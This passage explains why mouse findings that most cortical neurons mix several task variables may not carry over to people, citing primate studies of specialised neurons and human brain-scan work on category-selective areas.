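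The mouse results show very little about people. The mice did one simple task, and a neuron that seems to respond to a mixture of the task's variables might have a clear function in another situation. On average, the eight variables explained only 16 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Fusi accepts that neurons might behave differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

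Studies of other primates give a mixed picture, partly because "specialised" can mean several things. Western University's *Study shows the brain's building blocks are highly specialized* reports that neurons in different regions of the primate brain have structures and electrical properties suited to their region's function. A neuron could have such properties and still respond to many things. A specialised neuron may also have more than one function. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that face-selective neurons in macaques first respond in a way that suits detecting a face, then quickly switch to distinguishing one face from another.

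In people, researchers have mostly had to use brain scans. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* found that areas that respond most strongly to one category, such as faces, also respond to more varied features. But a scan combines the activity of many thousands of neurons at each point, so a mixed response could come from neurons that each respond to many features or from neighboring neurons that each respond to different ones. Posani and colleagues are now working with a group at Caltech to find out whether individual human neurons show the same pattern as those in mice.
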